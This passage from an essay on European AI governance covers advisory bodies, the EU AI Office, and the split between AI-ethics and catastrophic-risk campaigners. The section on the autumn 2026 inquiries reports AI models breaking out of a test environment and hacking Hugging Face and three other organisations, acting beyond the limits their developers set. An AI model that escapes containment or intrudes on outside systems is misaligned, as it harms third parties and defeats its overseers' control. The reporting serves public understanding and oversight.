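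Fox and Leicht give good reasons for a narrow remit. Companies will share secrets more readily with advisers who can't fine them, and a small team can become expert in one thing. The EU's AI Office has no mandate for national security, so it can't do this work for Germany. But a narrow remit misses the overlap between AI harms and catastrophic risk. An institute that tests whether a hospital's AI can be shut down, but has no reason to ask whether the nurses still know how to work without it, would miss part of the hospital's risk.

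| Body | Catastrophic risk | Rights and discrimination | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, though the high-risk rules start later | Tests and fines |
| Scientific Panel | Main subject | Some members' expertise | Alerts |
| Advisory Forum | Possible | Yes, with a permanent seat for the rights agency | Advice |
| INESIA (France) | Yes, as national security | No | Research and testing |
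| Dutch algorithm department | Marginal | Main subject | Coordination of supervisors |
| German AI institute | Intended, starting with cybersecurity | No | Research and advice |

The Bundesnetzagentur is a partial exception to the division in Germany. Besides taking part in the institute, it will coordinate supervision under the AI Act and oversee products that no other authority regulates, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2026). Its officials could learn from both jobs if the two teams talk. The BSI has insisted that the institute stay out of regulation, and companies want this too, so the teams may be limited in what they can share.

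### The inquiries of autumn 2026

The AI Office's first serious case was about containment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, two days before its new powers took effect.

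These incidents don't fit the division between present harms and future catastrophe. Outside organisations suffered intrusions by AI agents acting beyond the limits their developers had set.

Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. Officials asked about security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, and about outside evaluation and how people's use of the models is monitored. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control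 incidents, whether people can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, which creates a legal difficulty. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research, Stanciuc writes, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such research.

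The AI Office leads these inquiries, and the Act gives national ethics councils and TA offices no part in them. That is sensible for the technical questions, but whether an experiment that can reach other people's computers deserves the legal protection of research is not a technical question. The German Ethics Council worked through a similar question about viruses in 2014, but nobody has asked it to do the same for AI agents.

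### European groups took sides too

European campaigners were not slow to form rival camps, which suggests that shared venues don't prevent them. AlgorithmWatch, whose writers dismissed "longtermist abstractions" in 2025, is fairly clearly in the camp concerned with AI harms. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the training of the most powerful systems, is in the camp concerned with catastrophic risk. It began in Utrecht in 2023, more than three decades after the Netherlands set up its own technology assessment institute.

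PauseAI has since taken its case to Brussels. In February 2026 it held a meeting with members of the European Parliament, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of "a trajectory towards a loss of control", according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. The title is the campaign group's own summary, and the few politicians at the meeting do not represent the Parliament as a whole.

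Not every civil-liberties group shares AlgorithmWatch's view. The Humanistische Union, an old German civil-rights association, published Hügel's essay *„Mein Leben wird ganz wunderbar“*, which discusses the extinction statement and the pause letter, then surveillance, deepfakes and voter manipulation. Hügel grants that some readers will find the warnings of human displacement alarmist, but he thinks it would be unwise to ignore them and quotes Hans Jonas's imperative in support. He doesn't weigh the dangers against each other, but he takes both kinds seriously without belittling either.

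The safety side produced an earlier example in 2015, when the Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus, a German-speaking charity close to the existential-risk researchers, published the discussion paper *Künstliche Intelligenz*. Thomas Metzinger, who later drafted red lines for the EU's expert group, was one of its six authors. The paper discusses a credit program that discriminates although nobody designed it to, then mass unemployment, then superintelligence and machines that might suffer.

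The paper applies one set of principles, borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, to the whole range of AI harms and risks. People should be able to understand how an AI system works and predict what it will do, early enough to step in. The system should be hard to manipulate, and someone should clearly be responsible if it causes an accident. Someone refused a loan and someone afraid of losing control of AI can both use these principles. The paper's six proposed measures are more practical than much of what councils wrote later. They include a legal duty on manufacturers to invest more in safety, serious consideration of a basic income, and international research cooperation modelled on CERN. The paper also calls for ethics committees to supervise projects that might create AI capable of suffering, as committees already do for animal experiments.

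A safety organisation addressed both concerns in one text eight years before the public quarrel, without an ethics council prompting it. It did have a clear order of importance, and considered AI safety badly neglected. It gave up nothing by including discrimination, because it was not dividing a budget.

### What the negotiations over the AI Act did

The AI Act brought the camps closer together than any advisory opinion did, though they rarely signed anything jointly. In November 2021, more than a hundred civil-society groups, led by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), asked legislators to ban the most harmful uses and give rights to the people affected. The Future of Life Institute began lobbying that year for the Act to cover general-purpose systems, which the Commission's proposal had largely left out.

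In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group from the ethics camp, published a brief with the same central demand. Timnit Gebru, who was among those behind the brief, had attacked the Future of Life Institute's pause letter with her co-authors two weeks earlier. She and the Future of Life Institute disagreed about nearly everything in the letter's picture of the future, but both wanted Brussels to regulate the companies that build large models. France, Germany and Italy resisted this demand from both camps in November 2023, when they proposed that such companies follow codes of conduct instead.

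This is a real example of an incompletely theorised agreement. It needed a bill with a deadline, but it didn't require anyone to settle why large models are dangerous. It may not count as cooperation, since the two sides campaigned in parallel.

Once the Act was law, the alliances looked more conventional again. In April 2026, 35 organisations and researchers complained that the AI Office had given no clear timetable for the Advisory Forum, according to EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026). The signatories in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* include AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International, consumer and disability organisations, an anti-racism network and a trade union federation. The Forum matters to them because it is the only formal body under the Act with a guaranteed role for civil society, according to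 ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026).

### Other reasons for a milder dispute

Hostility between rival camps seems rarer in German, Dutch and Danish writing on AI than in American writing, though nobody has measured it by country. If the difference is real, advisory bodies are only one possible cause.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How it fits so far |
|---|---|---|
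| Shared advisory bodies | Calm wherever such a body works on AI | Badly for Britain |
| Few frontier laboratories | Quarrels near the big companies, calm elsewhere | Well for California and London |
| A small safety community with its own funders | More conflict as safety groups grow | Too early to tell in Brussels |
| A law to negotiate | Parallel demands while a bill is open | Well for 2021 to 2023 |

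The laboratories are probably the most important item in the table. In the United States, people from both camps have worked for the same few companies and fallen out with them, and sometimes with each other. Google's dismissal of Gebru in 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in 2021 gave the quarrel a personal history that most European researchers don't share. Funding also matters. A few large donors interested in catastrophic risk have paid for much of the safety field, while European digital-rights groups rely more on foundations concerned with democracy and justice. Groups that apply to different funders have less to fight over, but also fewer occasions to meet.

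Comparing countries that have an active council or TA office with countries that don't could separate some of these causes. Researchers might count joint letters, shared hearings and co-authored papers in each country. The share of co-authorship links that fall within a camp depends partly on the camps' relative sizes. If 90% of a country's researchers in the two fields work on ethics and 10% on safety, and they pick their co-authors at random, 82% of the links will be within a camp (0.9² + 0.1²). With two camps of equal size, it would be 50%. The 83.1% that Roytburg and Miller found could therefore mean deep division in a country with equal camps and almost none in a country with a 90/10 split.

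Even a careful count would cover perhaps twenty countries, and those with advisory bodies also tend to be rich, have strong data protection and lack a frontier laboratory. Changes over time would be more informative, for example if a government created a council after the quarrel had begun. Interviews could also help establish whether campaigners who testified at the same hearing began working together afterwards or had already known each other for years.

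Older technologies give some reason to doubt that advisory bodies can prevent rival camps. Denmark held citizen conferences on gene technology in 1987 and 1999, and TAB published several studies of genetically modified crops, yet activists in Germany were still tearing up trial fields in the 2000s. That conflict was between opponents and supporters of a technology, whereas the two AI camps both want to restrain the same companies. Advisory bodies may find it easier to prevent conflict between two kinds of critic, but the record on crops suggests they probably can't prevent it in general.
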